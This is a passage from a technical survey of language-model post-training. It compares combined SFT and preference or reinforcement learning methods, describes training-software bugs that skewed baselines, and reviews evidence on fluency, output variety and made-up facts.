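DPO could do similar damage, because its loss depends only on the gap between the log-probabilities of the preferred and rejected answers, measured relative to the reference model. Suppose training lowers the log-probability of the preferred answer by 2 and that of the rejected answer by 10. With $\beta$ at 0.1, the DPO loss falls from 0.69 to 0.37, even though the preferred answer is only 14% as probable as before. If that answer resembles the demonstrations, the model has lost part of what it learned from them.

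The obvious remedy is to keep an SFT loss on the preferred answer during preference tuning:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} + \lambda\, \mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}(y_w)$$

In the example, a $\lambda$ of 0.2 adds 0.40 to the loss, more than the 0.32 reduction from DPO, so the change would no longer lower the total loss. Meta's DPO stage for Llama 3 included such a term. Jiang and colleagues describe a related method that adds an SFT loss to DPO to limit over-optimization, using samples from the base model.

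ORPO (odds ratio preference optimization) goes further and merges the two stages into one. It needs no reference model and minimizes

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}(y_w) - \lambda \log \sigma\left( \log \frac{\mathrm{odds}(y_w)}{\mathrm{odds}(y_l)} \right), \qquad \mathrm{odds}(y) = \frac{p(y)}{1 - p(y)}$$

where $p(y)$ is the geometric mean of the probabilities the model gives to the answer's tokens. If $p$ is 0.6 for the preferred answer and 0.5 for the rejected one, their odds are 1.5 and 1, and the logarithm contributes a penalty of 0.51 times $\lambda$. The SFT term teaches the model to produce the preferred answer, while the second term separates it from the rejected one. Both methods learn from fixed pairs, so their results carry over to PPO only in part.

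### Mixing demonstrations into reinforcement learning

In mathematics, researchers mix the stages for a different reason. Reinforcement learning gets no signal from a problem the model never solves, and a demonstration can supply the solution. Researchers have proposed several ways to add demonstrations to the reinforcement learning stage.

For each problem, LUFFY adds one answer written by a stronger model to seven written by the model being trained. GRPO then compares each answer's reward with the average of all eight. If the seven attempts fail, they would normally all have an advantage of zero, and the model would learn nothing from them. If the stronger model's answer is correct, the average reward is 0.125, so that answer has an advantage of 0.875 and each failed attempt has one of −0.125. Prefix-RFT instead gives the model the opening of an expert solution and lets it write the rest.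 It applies an SFT loss to the opening and a reinforcement learning loss to the continuation.

ReLIFT alternates between reinforcement learning and SFT. It collects problems that the model fails during reinforcement learning, then runs SFT on expert solutions to them. SRFT adds the SFT and reinforcement learning losses in every batch, with weights that depend on how uncertain the model is about its next token. HPT uses SFT on the expert solution if every attempt at a problem fails, and GRPO otherwise. The share of SFT data in HPT falls to about 2% by the end of training, as the model learns to solve more problems on its own.

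Methods that mix SFT with reinforcement learning usually draw on tens of thousands of expert solutions. *Boosting Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards via Randomly Selected Few-Shot Guidance* introduces FEST, which uses 128. It applies a DPO loss with the demonstration as the preferred answer and the model's own attempt as the rejected one. Each update combines a weighted SFT step towards the demonstration with a step away from the attempt. The weight shrinks as the model comes to favor the demonstration, which limits overfitting on such a small set. In tests on a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters, FEST outperformed other mixed methods given the same 128 demonstrations. The listed baselines do not include SFT followed by reinforcement learning.

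Switching by success would need some adaptation for human feedback. A program can check whether all eight attempts failed, but a reward model only scores some answers higher than others. A developer would have to choose a score below which an answer counts as a failure, and errors in the reward model's scores would cause some answers to be misclassified.

### Two bugs in the SFT baselines

Many of these papers reported that mixing SFT and reinforcement learning worked better than doing SFT first and reinforcement learning second. *SFT-then-RL Outperforms Mixed-Policy Methods for LLM Reasoning* (Limozin, Durech and colleagues, 2026) traced much of this apparent advantage to faults in the software used for the SFT baselines.

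The larger fault was in DeepSpeed, a widely used library for training large models. A full batch of examples often doesn't fit in a graphics processor's memory, so the software splits it into smaller groups, computes an update from each, and adds these up before changing the model. To save more memory, developers can have the computer's main processor make that change. In that setting, DeepSpeed copied over only the first group's update and dropped the others. If a batch of 64 examples was split into eight groups of eight, the model learned from only eight examples. A code change in September 2024 had introduced the bug, which caused no crashes or warnings. It also affected TRL, OpenRLHF and Llama-Factory, three popular training packages that can run on top of DeepSpeed.

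The second fault was in how OpenRLHF averaged the SFT loss. It averaged within each group and then averaged the groups, when it should have averaged over all the answer tokens in a batch. If one group has 100 tokens with an average loss of 2, and another has 900 tokens with an average loss of 1, the correct average is 1.1. The faulty method gives 1.5, because each token in the small group counts nine times as much as a token in the large one. This method is harmless in pretraining, where every group has the same number of tokens, but answers in SFT vary in length.

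The team measured the damage by training the same SFT model three times with each combination of fixes. The base model was Qwen2.5-Math-7B, and the demonstrations were about 46,000 mathematics solutions written by DeepSeek-R1. The scores are averages over five mathematics tests and one general knowledge test.

| SFT software | Average score |
|---|---|
| OpenRLHF with both bugs | 48.3 |
| Averaging repaired | 49.1 |
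| DeepSpeed repaired | 53.4 |
| Both repaired | 54.0 |
| verl, a separate package without DeepSpeed | 53.8 |

The repaired software agrees with verl, which is good evidence that the repairs are right. Limozin's team also points out that the DeepSpeed bug biased the published comparisons. The mixed methods ran in verl, so the bug weakened only the SFT models they were compared with.

SRFT's SFT baseline was weak because of its training settings rather than a bug. It used a learning rate ten times lower than in the other papers and a batch twice as large. Limozin and colleagues averaged 48.3 with those settings and 53.8 with the usual ones, which reduced SRFT's lead over SFT on these tests from 7.6 points to 2.1. They could not confirm the exact SFT setup for ReLIFT and HPT, and assumed that both had inherited the faulty software.

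### The corrected comparison

The team ran 500 steps of GRPO on sound SFT models and compared the results with five methods that mix SFT and RL. It retrained LUFFY and ReLIFT once each and took the other scores from the original papers. The table covers six mathematics tests for Qwen, three tests of science and general knowledge, and five mathematics tests for Llama 3.1 8B.

| Method | Qwen, mathematics | Qwen, other subjects | Llama, mathematics |
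|---|---|---|---|
| SFT alone | 52.2 | 52.4 | 33.9 |
| SFT, then reinforcement learning | 57.0 | 59.9 | 43.7 |
| LUFFY | 46.3 | 58.0 | 14.4 |
| ReLIFT | 48.8 | 56.2 | 15.6 |
| SRFT | 53.2 | 62.5 | 16.2 |
| Prefix-RFT | 51.8 | 58.4 | 17.0 |
| HPT | 52.7 | 59.0 | 21.5 |

In mathematics, the sequence beat the best mixed method by 3.8 points on Qwen and 22.2 on Llama. Outside mathematics, SRFT still led by 2.6 points. On one of the non-mathematics tests, a set of graduate-level science questions with four options each, SFT alone scored 24.6, about the same as guessing. Reinforcement learning raised that to 40.6, although it also used only mathematics data for training.

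The difference between the two base models supports the usual argument for starting with SFT. Qwen2.5-Math was pretrained on far more mathematics than Llama. After SFT, Llama earned about 60% of the available reward from the first step of reinforcement learning. With LUFFY and ReLIFT, it started near zero and never passed 30%, because it had to learn the subject and refine its answers at the same time, and it learned slowly from a few expert answers scattered among many failures.

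The Llama figures need some care. SRFT, Prefix-RFT and HPT had used a simpler prompt because earlier researchers believed that Llama could not follow the full one, but it did so without trouble after proper SFT. LUFFY and ReLIFT did no better when the team retrained them with the full prompt, so the difference in prompts probably explains little of the gap. On Qwen, the retrained LUFFY scored 3.8 points below the 50.1 its developers reported, but even 50.1 is well below the sequence's score.

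For the same number of steps, the full run would need roughly twice as much computation as LUFFY by the team's own accounting. This is because the sequence includes a whole SFT stage and the model gave longer answers during reinforcement learning. The researchers therefore also tried a short version, with only 50 steps of reinforcement learning at a higher learning rate.

| Method (Qwen) | Computation (10¹⁹ operations) | Mathematics | Other subjects |
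|---|---|---|---|
| SFT, then 50 steps | 3.63 | 55.6 | 59.2 |
| LUFFY | 6.65 | 46.3 | 58.0 |
| ReLIFT | 8.76 | 48.8 | 56.2 |

The short version still beat every mixed method in mathematics while using a little over half of LUFFY's computation, so it is much stronger evidence for the sequence than the full run is.

Mixing might still help as a later step. The published methods replace the separate SFT stage, and the comparison did not test any of them on a model that had already gone through correctly implemented SFT. The results also cover only mathematical training and models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. The software bug is a more immediate concern for research on human feedback. Any study that trained its SFT baseline with the faulty DeepSpeed setting after September 2024 may have overstated what its second stage added, though the InstructGPT and Reddit studies predate the bug.

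### Choosing which SFT model to train further

If SFT comes first, a developer has to decide when it is finished. Kang, Kuchnik and colleagues (2025), in *Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training*, found that the version that scores best on the target tests often isn't the best one to train further with reinforcement learning. That version is the natural choice, especially in companies where separate teams handle SFT and reinforcement learning. They trained hundreds of models with up to 12 billion parameters with SFT and then GRPO, and tested them on seven sets of mathematics problems.

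Repeating the same demonstrations could make the score after SFT a misleading guide to the final score. Models that went over them up to eight times did better after SFT than models that went over them twice, but worse after reinforcement learning. Short demonstrations had a similar effect. Models learned them quickly because they resembled what the models would have written anyway, but then gained less from reinforcement learning than models trained on solutions of varied length. In one set of experiments with Llama 3 8B, the SFT score explained only 43% of the variation in the final score. In an extreme case, more SFT raised the score of a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model before reinforcement learning and lowered it afterwards.

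Two other measurements worked better. These were the loss on demonstrations that the model had not trained on, which rises when a model has begun to memorize, and pass@64, the chance that at least one of 64 attempts at a problem is correct. A model that always solves half of the problems and never solves the rest has a better ordinary score than a model that solves each problem in 30% of attempts (50% against 30%). But the first model's pass@64 is also 50%, while the second's is nearly 100%. Reinforcement learning can make occasional successes routine, so it can improve the second model far more.

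The table shows how well each measurement ranked the SFT models by their final scores, where 1 would be a perfect ranking.

| What varied in SFT | Model | Ordinary SFT score | Held-out loss | pass@64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amount of data and number of passes | Llama 3 8B | 0.75 | 0.94 | 0.95 |
| Amount of data and number of passes | Mistral NeMo 12B | 0.78 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Choice of demonstrations | Llama 3 8B | 0.69 | – | 0.94 |
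| Choice of demonstrations | Mistral NeMo 12B | 0.70 | – | 0.98 |

The last two rows omit held-out loss because there is no common set for comparing it fairly across models trained on different kinds of demonstrations. The ordinary score is still useful, with correlations of about 0.7. It fails mainly when developers raise it through repetition or easy examples.

Scores after SFT can also mislead when used to choose an SFT loss. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Good SFT Optimizes for SFT, Better SFT Prepares for Reinforcement Learning*, trained models on logic puzzles with many variants of the loss, then applied identical reinforcement learning to each. For one Qwen model, the variant with the best score after SFT had the worst score after reinforcement learning. Pass@k rankings after SFT did not always match the final rankings either, so Kang and colleagues' predictor may work better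 for comparing datasets than for comparing losses.

Zhang and colleagues blame a mismatch between the demonstrations and what the model itself would write. Their remedy, PEAR, gives each token in a demonstration a weight that depends on the tokens after it:

$$G_t = \gamma^{T-t} \prod_{j=t+1}^{T} \frac{\pi_\theta(y_j \mid x, y_{<j})}{\pi_{\text{demo}}(y_j \mid x, y_{<j})}$$

Here $\pi_{\text{demo}}$ is the model that wrote the demonstration, and $\gamma$ is a discount, unrelated to InstructGPT's coefficient. Suppose two tokens remain. $\pi_{\text{demo}}$ gave them probabilities of 0.9 and 0.8, and the model being trained gives them 0.1 and 0.2. Without a discount, the weight is 0.02 divided by 0.72, or about 0.03. The model being trained would almost never continue this way, so it would gain little from learning the step that leads there. In practice the program limits extreme weights, since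 a product over thousands of tokens can be very large or very small.

The gains were large in the best cases. After reinforcement learning, one Qwen model solved 38.3% of the logic puzzles, compared with 13.1% when it had started from ordinary SFT. A 1.5-billion-parameter model's pass@8 on the AIME 2025 mathematics competition rose from 5% to 35%, but that test has only 30 problems.

The InstructGPT project offers a little evidence from human feedback. Its SFT models' ratings kept improving after overfitting had begun, a pattern that Kang's team later found in mathematics. To choose a starting point for PPO, the researchers compared models trained for one or two passes, with 0%, 10% or 50% pretraining text mixed in. Labelers preferred the finished models that had started from the 10% mix, but Ouyang and colleagues judged that PPO was not very sensitive to the choice. None of the options they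 list was heavily overtrained, so the experiment doesn't show whether too much SFT would harm RLHF as it harms reinforcement learning in mathematics.

### One algorithm for every stage

*Training Foundation Models with a Single Algorithm* (Song, Zhang and colleagues, October 2026) argues that pretraining, SFT and reinforcement learning can all use the same loss, leaving only the choice of which data to train on at each moment. The standard sequence would then be one possible schedule, in which the data change abruptly between stages.

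Pretraining and SFT already share a loss. To include reinforcement learning, the researchers use a method called MaxRL, which maximizes the logarithm of the chance of success. For a prompt $x$, let $p_\theta(x)$ be the total probability of all correct answers. Then

$$\nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(x) = \frac{1}{p_\theta(x)} \sum_{y \text{ correct}} \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta^+}\big[ \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) \big]$$

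where $\pi_\theta^+$ is the model's own distribution restricted to correct answers. The last expression is the SFT update, with the model's correct answers as the demonstrations. In practice the model writes 16 answers to each prompt. If four are correct, the share of successes is 0.25, so the tokens in each correct answer get a weight of 1/0.25 = 4, and wrong answers get zero. Those weighted answers can go into the same batch as human text or expert solutions.

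The first experiment used a very small model, with 124 million parameters, trained from scratch. The model was trained on 20 billion tokens of general text and 510 million tokens of worked solutions to logic puzzles, then with reinforcement learning on puzzles that combined the reasoning steps in new ways. In the staged version, the model studied the solutions between pretraining and reinforcement learning. This middle stage is called "midtraining" in the paper, but learning from worked solutions is close to SFT. In the unified version, the solutions made up 3% to 33% of the tokens late in pretraining, and a few more appeared in every batch of reinforcement learning.

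The best staged model solved 24.5% of the puzzles in a single attempt, and the best unified models solved more. The unified models also did better on larger puzzles, including a size that neither kind of training had covered. However, the researchers tried at least 25 unified combinations and only six staged ones, which gave the unified approach more chances of a good result. At equal total computation, staged training was more accurate at intermediate budgets, and unified training was more accurate at the smallest and largest.

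The staged and unified models differed most clearly in how much they forgot. Before reinforcement learning, the loss on general text was 2.54 for the model that had seen no puzzle solutions and at most 2.54 for the unified models. Among the staged models, the lowest loss was 4.14, and the model that later became best at puzzles had a loss of 12.36. The staged models were trained on only puzzle solutions for up to two billion tokens, so their losses are probably much worse than they would be after SFT on a varied dataset. Mixing in general text reduced forgetting, as it had in InstructGPT.

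Of the six staged runs, the one with the highest ordinary score and the highest pass@16 before reinforcement learning finished last after it, with 12.2%. This shows that both measures can fail to predict the outcome of reinforcement learning, though the conditions were harsher than those Kang's team used, since all six runs solved only about 1% to 2% of the puzzles before that stage.

In a second experiment with more realistic data, Song and colleagues trained a 760-million-parameter model on general text, then ran reinforcement learning on mathematics. They mixed in a varied collection of web pages, code and worked reasoning at different rates. In the staged version, they trained the model on this collection before reinforcement learning.

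| Training | Mathematics (MATH-500) | Grade-school math (GSM8K) | Science questions (SciQ) | Coding (HumanEval+) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 6.5 | 17.8 | 51.0 | 12.0 |
| Staged | 17.0 | 31.4 | 53.0 | 15.5 |
| Reinforcement learning, nothing mixed in | 16.8 | 32.7 | 50.2 | 15.2 |
| 0.5% mixed in | 16.8 | 31.7 | 62.0 | 12.0 |
| 5% mixed in | 16.9 | 30.8 | 65.1 | 10.9 |

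Mixing barely affected mathematics, helped with science questions and hurt coding. The science test only accepted answers that began with the right letter, so some of that gain may come from better formatting. But the model also improved from 37.0 to 40.8 on MMLU, a general knowledge test that doesn't depend on how it writes its answer. Stopping the mixing halfway through training recovered much of the coding score and kept the gain in science. The researchers then gave the staged model and four of the mixed models the same further training in coding. The mixed models finished with higher coding scores despite starting lower, which suggests that they had remained easier to train.

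Two further tests are relevant to InstructGPT's design. No KL penalty tested matched the benefits of mixing, and the strongest substantially reduced mathematical performance. The researchers also compared their single loss with InstructGPT's method, which adds a second loss with a fixed coefficient. The separate losses often did better on the puzzles that included larger sizes, although the best coefficient varied between setups. The gains therefore seem to come mostly from mixing the data, and less from using a single loss.

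The theory extends to graded rewards between 0 and 1, so a developer could in principle use a reward model's scores by rescaling them. But all of these experiments used program-checked answers, and the puzzle runs had no KL penalty. With a reward model, training on the highest-scoring answers without a KL penalty or similar constraint would risk over-optimization, which mixing demonstrations into each batch might or might not limit. InstructGPT used both a KL penalty and pretraining text during reinforcement learning.

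## Measurements of fluency and variety

Whether combining SFT and RLHF makes text more fluent, as people expect, depends on how fluency is defined, because base models already write grammatical sentences.

### Four meanings of fluency

| Meaning | Typical measure | Do base models have it? |
|---|---|---|
| Grammatical text | Errors counted by readers or software, or perplexity as a rough substitute | Usually |
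| Coherence over a whole answer | Ratings from people or a model judge | Often, at least in short texts |
| Readable format | Programs that check layout, length or language | Not reliably |
| Fit to the conversation | Labels for each reply, or comparisons between replies | Not reliably |

Many studies combine fluency with other properties in one score. Klypa and Cherednichenko (2026), in *Diversity in Large Language Models under Supervised Fine-Tuning*, had a model judge give a single score from 0 to 5 for coherence, consistency and fluency, so a higher score does not show which of the three improved.

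Perplexity measures how well a model predicts a given text. It is the exponential of the average loss per token:

$$\mathrm{PPL} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\right)$$

If a model assigns probabilities of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.9 to the three tokens of a text, its perplexity on that text is 2.23. On average, the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing between 2.23 equally likely tokens.

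Low perplexity requires a good grasp of grammar, but it is measured on text that someone else wrote, and the model always sees the correct preceding words. It doesn't measure what the model writes by itself, or whether it answers a question. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) found in *LIMA* that as SFT continued, their model's perplexity on 2,000 held-out forum examples got worse while ChatGPT's ratings of its answers improved. They therefore chose the final version by hand, using 50 prompts. The InstructGPT team had seen a similar pattern with human ratings.

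### What SFT changes

Base models fail as assistants mainly because their output has the wrong format or doesn't fit the conversation. When asked for a story, for example, GPT-3 produced three more requests.

*LIMA* tested how little SFT a model needs to produce good answers. The team fine-tuned a LLaMA model with 65 billion parameters on 1,000 examples, without RLHF. They took 750 examples from Stack Exchange, wikiHow and Reddit and 50 from an existing collection of language tasks, and wrote the other 200 themselves. Crowdworkers compared the resulting model's answers to 300 prompts with those of other systems. They judged LIMA's answer at least as good as GPT-4's in 43% of cases, and at least as good as that of DaVinci003, an OpenAI model trained with RLHF, in 65%.

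Zhou and colleagues took this as support for their "superficial alignment hypothesis", which holds that a model learns almost all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and that later training teaches it which formats to use with people. The comparison with DaVinci003 does not show that 1,000 demonstrations can replace RLHF, because the two systems had different base models.

A smaller experiment tested more directly whether replies fit the conversation. None of LIMA's 1,000 training examples was a dialogue, and in ten test conversations, 15 of its 42 replies failed to do what the user wanted. Adding 30 dialogues to the training data and retraining the model reduced the failures to 1 in 46 replies and raised the share of excellent replies from 45% to 76%. This is a large improvement, though ten conversations are a small sample.

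Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023), in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, had Llama 2's 7-billion-parameter chat model answer 1,000 prompts. For each token in the answers, they gave the base model the preceding text and checked how highly it ranked the token the chat model had chosen. The base model ranked that token first 77.7% of the time and in its top three 92.2% of the time. The tokens it ranked lower mostly concerned style or safety, such as "Thank", "However" and "cannot", and they clustered near the start of answers. Two models that had gone through SFT but not RLHF showed a similar pattern.

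These percentages understate the effect of post-training, because the base model was always given the chat model's opening. If the chat model starts to refuse a request, the base model can easily predict the rest of the refusal, even if it would have complied on its own. Stylistic words can also affect whether an answer is correct. In an example from *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (2025), opening with "To find" led the model to solve the problem step by step. The paper reports that this structure helps models reach correct answers more consistently.

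### Evidence against the strong form of the hypothesis

Later work supports the claim about format but not the claim about abilities. Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024), in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, trained Llama 3 8B on increasing numbers of worked school mathematics problems. Most of the improvement in formatting came from the first 100 examples, while errors in reasoning and arithmetic kept falling up to the full set of 7,500.

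The team also trained one copy of the model on the LIMA examples and another on 1,000 of the mathematics problems. The LIMA version solved 14.7% of the test problems and the mathematics version 46.5%. But when GPT-4o compared their answers to the same problems, it chose the LIMA version 84.4% of the time and the mathematics version 0.24% of the time. A model can therefore achieve a high win rate through a conversational manner even when most of its answers are wrong. This weakens the original case for the hypothesis, which rested largely on win rates for open-ended prompts.

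*What makes Reasoning Models Different?* (2025) likewise argues that reasoning ability may be less superficial than the earlier studies implied. *Reinforcement Learning Restores Reasoning after Corrupted SFT* (2026) suggests that SFT can teach the form of an answer and leave the reasoning to reinforcement learning. In its experiments on a base model with 1 billion parameters, a minimal SFT stage that taught only this form was enough for reinforcement learning to improve the reasoning. The rewards depended on checkable results, not human ratings.

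### Reinforcement learning without SFT

DeepSeek trained R1-Zero by applying reinforcement learning directly to a base model, and the resulting model's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes switched between English and Chinese. *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) attributes the switching to a base model trained mainly on those two languages. The reward had two equally weighted parts, one for a correct result and one for putting the reasoning and the answer between the required markers. During training, the model's accuracy on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. It also learned to use the markers, but neither part of the reward favored readable text.

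For R1, DeepSeek first ran SFT on readable solutions. The win rate on Arena-Hard rose from 53.6% for R1-Zero to 77.0%. Scores fell most on difficult problems, from 88.1% to 58.0% on a Chinese mathematics olympiad and from 75.8% to 66.1% on graduate-level science questions. Later stages recovered only part of these losses, and the finished R1 scored 78.8% on the olympiad and 71.5% on the science questions.

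*DeepSeek-R1* defines the reward for staying in one language, which slightly lowered performance, as

$$r_{\text{language}} = \frac{\text{words in the target language}}{\text{all words in the reasoning}}$$

Reasoning with 900 of its 1,000 words in the target language receives a reward of 0.9. Even with this reward, R1 may reason and reply in English when a user writes in a language other than English or Chinese. DeepSeek's stage-by-stage results do not include a readability score, so the evidence that readability improved is limited to the team's description and indirect measures such as Arena-Hard.

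R1-Zero is limited evidence about RLHF because none of its rewards came from human ratings. People notice when an answer changes language halfway through, and a reward model trained on their choices could penalize the change. Anthropic's early assistant, which started from a context-distilled model, learned to converse well through RLHF without SFT on human demonstrations. R1-Zero is better evidence for the narrower claim that reinforcement learning does not make text readable unless the reward depends on readability.

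### Which stage reduces variety

SFT and preference tuning can both make a model's answers to the same prompt more alike. Kirk and colleagues found a severe loss of variety in summaries after PPO. Klypa and Cherednichenko measured the effect of SFT alone on six models using Self-BLEU, which scores the overlap in words and phrases between answers from 0 to 100. For short stories by a 12-billion-parameter Mistral model, SFT raised the overlap from 11.4 to 22.5 and the quality score from 3.9 to 4.8. The only exception to the loss of variety was Qwen3-8B on the same stories, where overlap fell slightly. That model had already been post-trained, so it was not a true base model before SFT.

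Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, followed two 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 models through every stage. The table shows how much of the base model's variety in meaning remained, averaged over 15 tasks.

| Stage completed | Olmo 3 Think | Olmo 3 Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | 38% | 62% |
| DPO | 34% | 39% |
| Reinforcement learning | 38% | 34% |

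Think's demonstrations came from only two other models. Instruct started from Think's SFT model and then trained on demonstrations from a wider range of sources, which restored some of the variety. DPO then removed much of what SFT had restored. The same method can have very different effects depending on the data and on how much variety earlier stages have left. Versions trained by reinforcement learning directly from the base model kept 93% of its variety but solved only 50% to 61% of school mathematics problems, compared with 93% for Think.

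These models used DPO and program-checked rewards, so the figures for their later stages may not apply to RLHF. The SFT results are more relevant because SFT works the same way whatever follows it. *Assessing Diversity Collapse in Reasoning* also found an early loss of variety. During SFT, models became more likely to solve a problem in one attempt but less likely to solve it at least once in many attempts, and reinforcement learning did not reverse the decline. *Attributing Mode Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models* reports that SFT and reward-based training affect the variety of next-token predictions and the variety of whole answers differently, so which stage appears responsible for the loss can depend on the measure.

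### Chat templates

Part of the loss of variety depends on how people prompt the finished model. Chat systems wrap each request in a template, a fixed pattern of markers that separates the user's words from the assistant's. In *The Price of Format*, Yun, An and colleagues (2025) gave five tuned models the same requests both in the full template and as plain instructions. The plain version produced more varied output in 41 of 45 comparisons. When they asked one model for a random news item 1,024 times, the templated prompt produced mostly science stories, while the plain prompt also produced sports, health and politics.

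Even the plain words "user" and "assistant" reduced variety, probably because they appeared throughout SFT and the model learned to associate them with a narrow style of answer. Removing them has a drawback, because the models did better at mathematics and at following precise instructions when the prompt format matched the one in training.

The experiment did not include the base models, so it can't show how much of their variety a plain prompt recovers. Other changes in prompting help less. When Karouzos and colleagues made the Think models answer without reasoning first, accuracy fell on difficult tasks but variety barely changed.

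### Variety among good answers

A model can lose variety simply by making fewer mistakes. Shypula, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content*, therefore counted only usable answers. They gave models 108 open-ended programming tasks and drew 32 programs for each. A program was valid if it ran without errors on every test input, and two programs were different if they gave different outputs. Their score is

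$$\frac{\text{number of different valid programs}}{\text{number of programs generated}}$$

Suppose an SFT model writes 32 programs, of which 10 are valid and 9 of those are different. Its score is 9/32, or 0.28. If a preference-tuned model also writes 32 programs, with 28 valid and 18 of those different, it scores 0.56. The preference-tuned model gives a user twice as many different working programs, even though it repeats itself more, with only 64% of its valid programs being different, against 90% for the SFT model.

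Preference-tuned models scored higher than SFT models overall, although their valid programs contained more duplicates. The advantage over SFT was large and statistically significant for models that had also gone through reinforcement learning, but not for those trained with DPO alone. The researchers compared SFT models only with preference-tuned models from the same developer, so the reinforcement learning comparison included only Tülu 3 models. Those models were trained with DPO and program-checked rewards, so the comparison doesn't directly test RLHF. Preference-tuned models also did better in creative writing, but a language model judged both quality and similarity in that test.

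How much of the loss of variety is harmless depends on the task. Karouzos and colleagues compared the variety of all answers with the variety of correct ones. On one coding test, less than 10% of the loss remained when they counted only correct programs, so most of it came from removing errors. On a test of following precise instructions, 83% remained. For stories, which have no correct answer, the effective number of distinct versions among 16 samples fell from 6.9 to about 2.6. Model judges preferred the tuned models' stories to the base model's more than 97% of the time, but each judgment covered single stories, so it could not penalize a model for writing similar stories repeatedly.

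### Raters' taste for familiar text

Preference data may reduce variety even when many answers are equally good. *Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) cites earlier research that traces some of the loss to biases in such data. A taste for familiar wording would be a bias of this kind, and the formula for the best policy shows how strongly it could act. Suppose raters' choices add a small bonus, $\alpha \log \pi_{\text{SFT}}(y \mid x)$, to the reward of every answer. The best policy becomes

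$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{SFT}}(y \mid x)^{\,1 + \alpha/\beta}\; e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

If three equally good answers have SFT probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, RLHF without the bonus would leave these probabilities unchanged. With InstructGPT's $\beta$ of 0.02 and an invented $\alpha$ of 0.04, the exponent is 3 and the probabilities become 0.78, 0.17 and 0.05. Even a weak preference has this effect because $\beta$ is small. The mechanism could therefore work, but how much of the observed loss of variety it explains depends on the size of $\alpha$ in real comparisons.

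### Attempts to restore variety

One approach changes the SFT loss. GEM, from 2024, computes the loss on a sharpened copy of the model's probabilities, so the loss can fall without the model itself becoming as confident. Klypa and Cherednichenko's TOFU also gives extra weight to tokens the model predicts poorly, so that the model doesn't lose rare patterns in the data. The table shows their results for Mistral 12B on short open-ended prompts.

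| Training | Overlap between answers (lower is more varied) | Quality mark (0 to 5) |
|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 12.7 | 3.8 |
| Standard SFT | 44.5 | 4.2 |
| GEM | 27.7 | 4.1 |
| TOFU | 21.2 | 4.0 |

TOFU avoided about three quarters of the increase in overlap but lost half of the gain in quality. In mathematics, it helped a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model solve more problems at least once over repeated attempts than standard SFT did (38.6% compared with 30.9% on one test), although the average attempt was no more successful. The resulting model should be a better starting point for reinforcement learning, but the researchers did not run that stage.

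Other methods build variety into preference tuning or reinforcement learning. DivPO, a form of DPO, uses rare, high-quality answers as the preferred examples and common, low-quality answers as the rejected ones. MoDA, the method in *Forty Shades of Blue*, uses GRPO and gives the model six roles identified only by number. Each role answers the same prompt, and an answer earns a bonus for differing from the most similar of the other five. The bonus applies only if a reward model scores the answer above a threshold based on the original model's answers, which prevents the model from earning reward with nonsense.

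The researchers trained Qwen3-8B with both methods and tested it without its reasoning mode. On held-out open-ended prompts, the average distance in meaning between answers was 0.13 for the original model, 0.27 after DivPO and 0.48 after MoDA. Average accuracy on seven standard tests rose from 62.9% to 73.2% with MoDA, but two of the tests account for most of the gain, and accuracy on school mathematics rose only from 84.5% to 86.7%.

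MoDA's benefit varied by task. When the model proposed future scientific papers, MoDA added little variety and lowered the quality score from 4.25 to 3.96. On a benchmark of creative prompts, with reasoning switched on, it roughly tripled variety, but quality fell from 4.90 to 3.39. MoDA is closer to RLHF than the program-checked methods are because its reward comes from a reward model. However, its evaluation was automatic, so whether people would find the additional answers useful is still unknown.

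## Measurements of factual errors and confidence

Developers expect the combination of SFT and RLHF to reduce factual errors, but the evidence is mixed. This is partly because researchers use "hallucination" both for statements that the given text does not support and for statements that are false about the world. Training can reduce one kind of error while increasing the other.

### InstructGPT's made-up facts

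Ouyang and colleagues measured hallucinations on closed-domain tasks, such as summarization, where the answer should contain only information from the prompt. Labelers marked whether each answer contained made-up information. They reported rates of 21% for InstructGPT and 41% for GPT-3. Since GPT-3 had neither SFT nor RLHF, this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of RLHF. OpenAI's announcement of the models also gives a rate for the SFT model, combined across the three model sizes.

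| Share of answers | GPT-3 | SFT | InstructGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Containing made-up facts (closed-domain tasks) | 41.4% | 7.8% | 17.2% |
| Appropriate for a customer assistant | 81.1% | 88.0% | 90.2% |

The announcement's rate for InstructGPT is a little lower than the paper's, but by either figure the RLHF model made up facts more than twice as often as the SFT model. On these tasks, SFT accounts for the whole improvement over GPT-3. InstructGPT started from a different SFT run than this baseline, so RLHF may not account for the entire increase in made-up facts.

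Length is one possible explanation, because labelers marked whole answers and a longer answer had more chances to fail. In a hypothetical case where each sentence had a 3% chance of containing something made up, 9% of three-sentence answers would fail, compared with 17% of six-sentence answers. This explanation is consistent with the SFT model having learned from short demonstrations.

OpenAI told labelers to put helpfulness first when they labeled training data, but to put truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation. The reward model therefore learned a somewhat different standard from the one used in the test. The test also covers only summarization, closed question answering and extraction, which together made up about 9% of customers' prompts.

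### InstructGPT's answers to questions about the world

The InstructGPT team tested whether the models' claims about the world were true using TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that invite common misconceptions, such as whether coughing can stop a heart attack. The table shows automatic scores for the 175-billion-parameter models. For the lower two rows, the prompt also included an instruction to reply "I have no comment" unless the model was completely certain.

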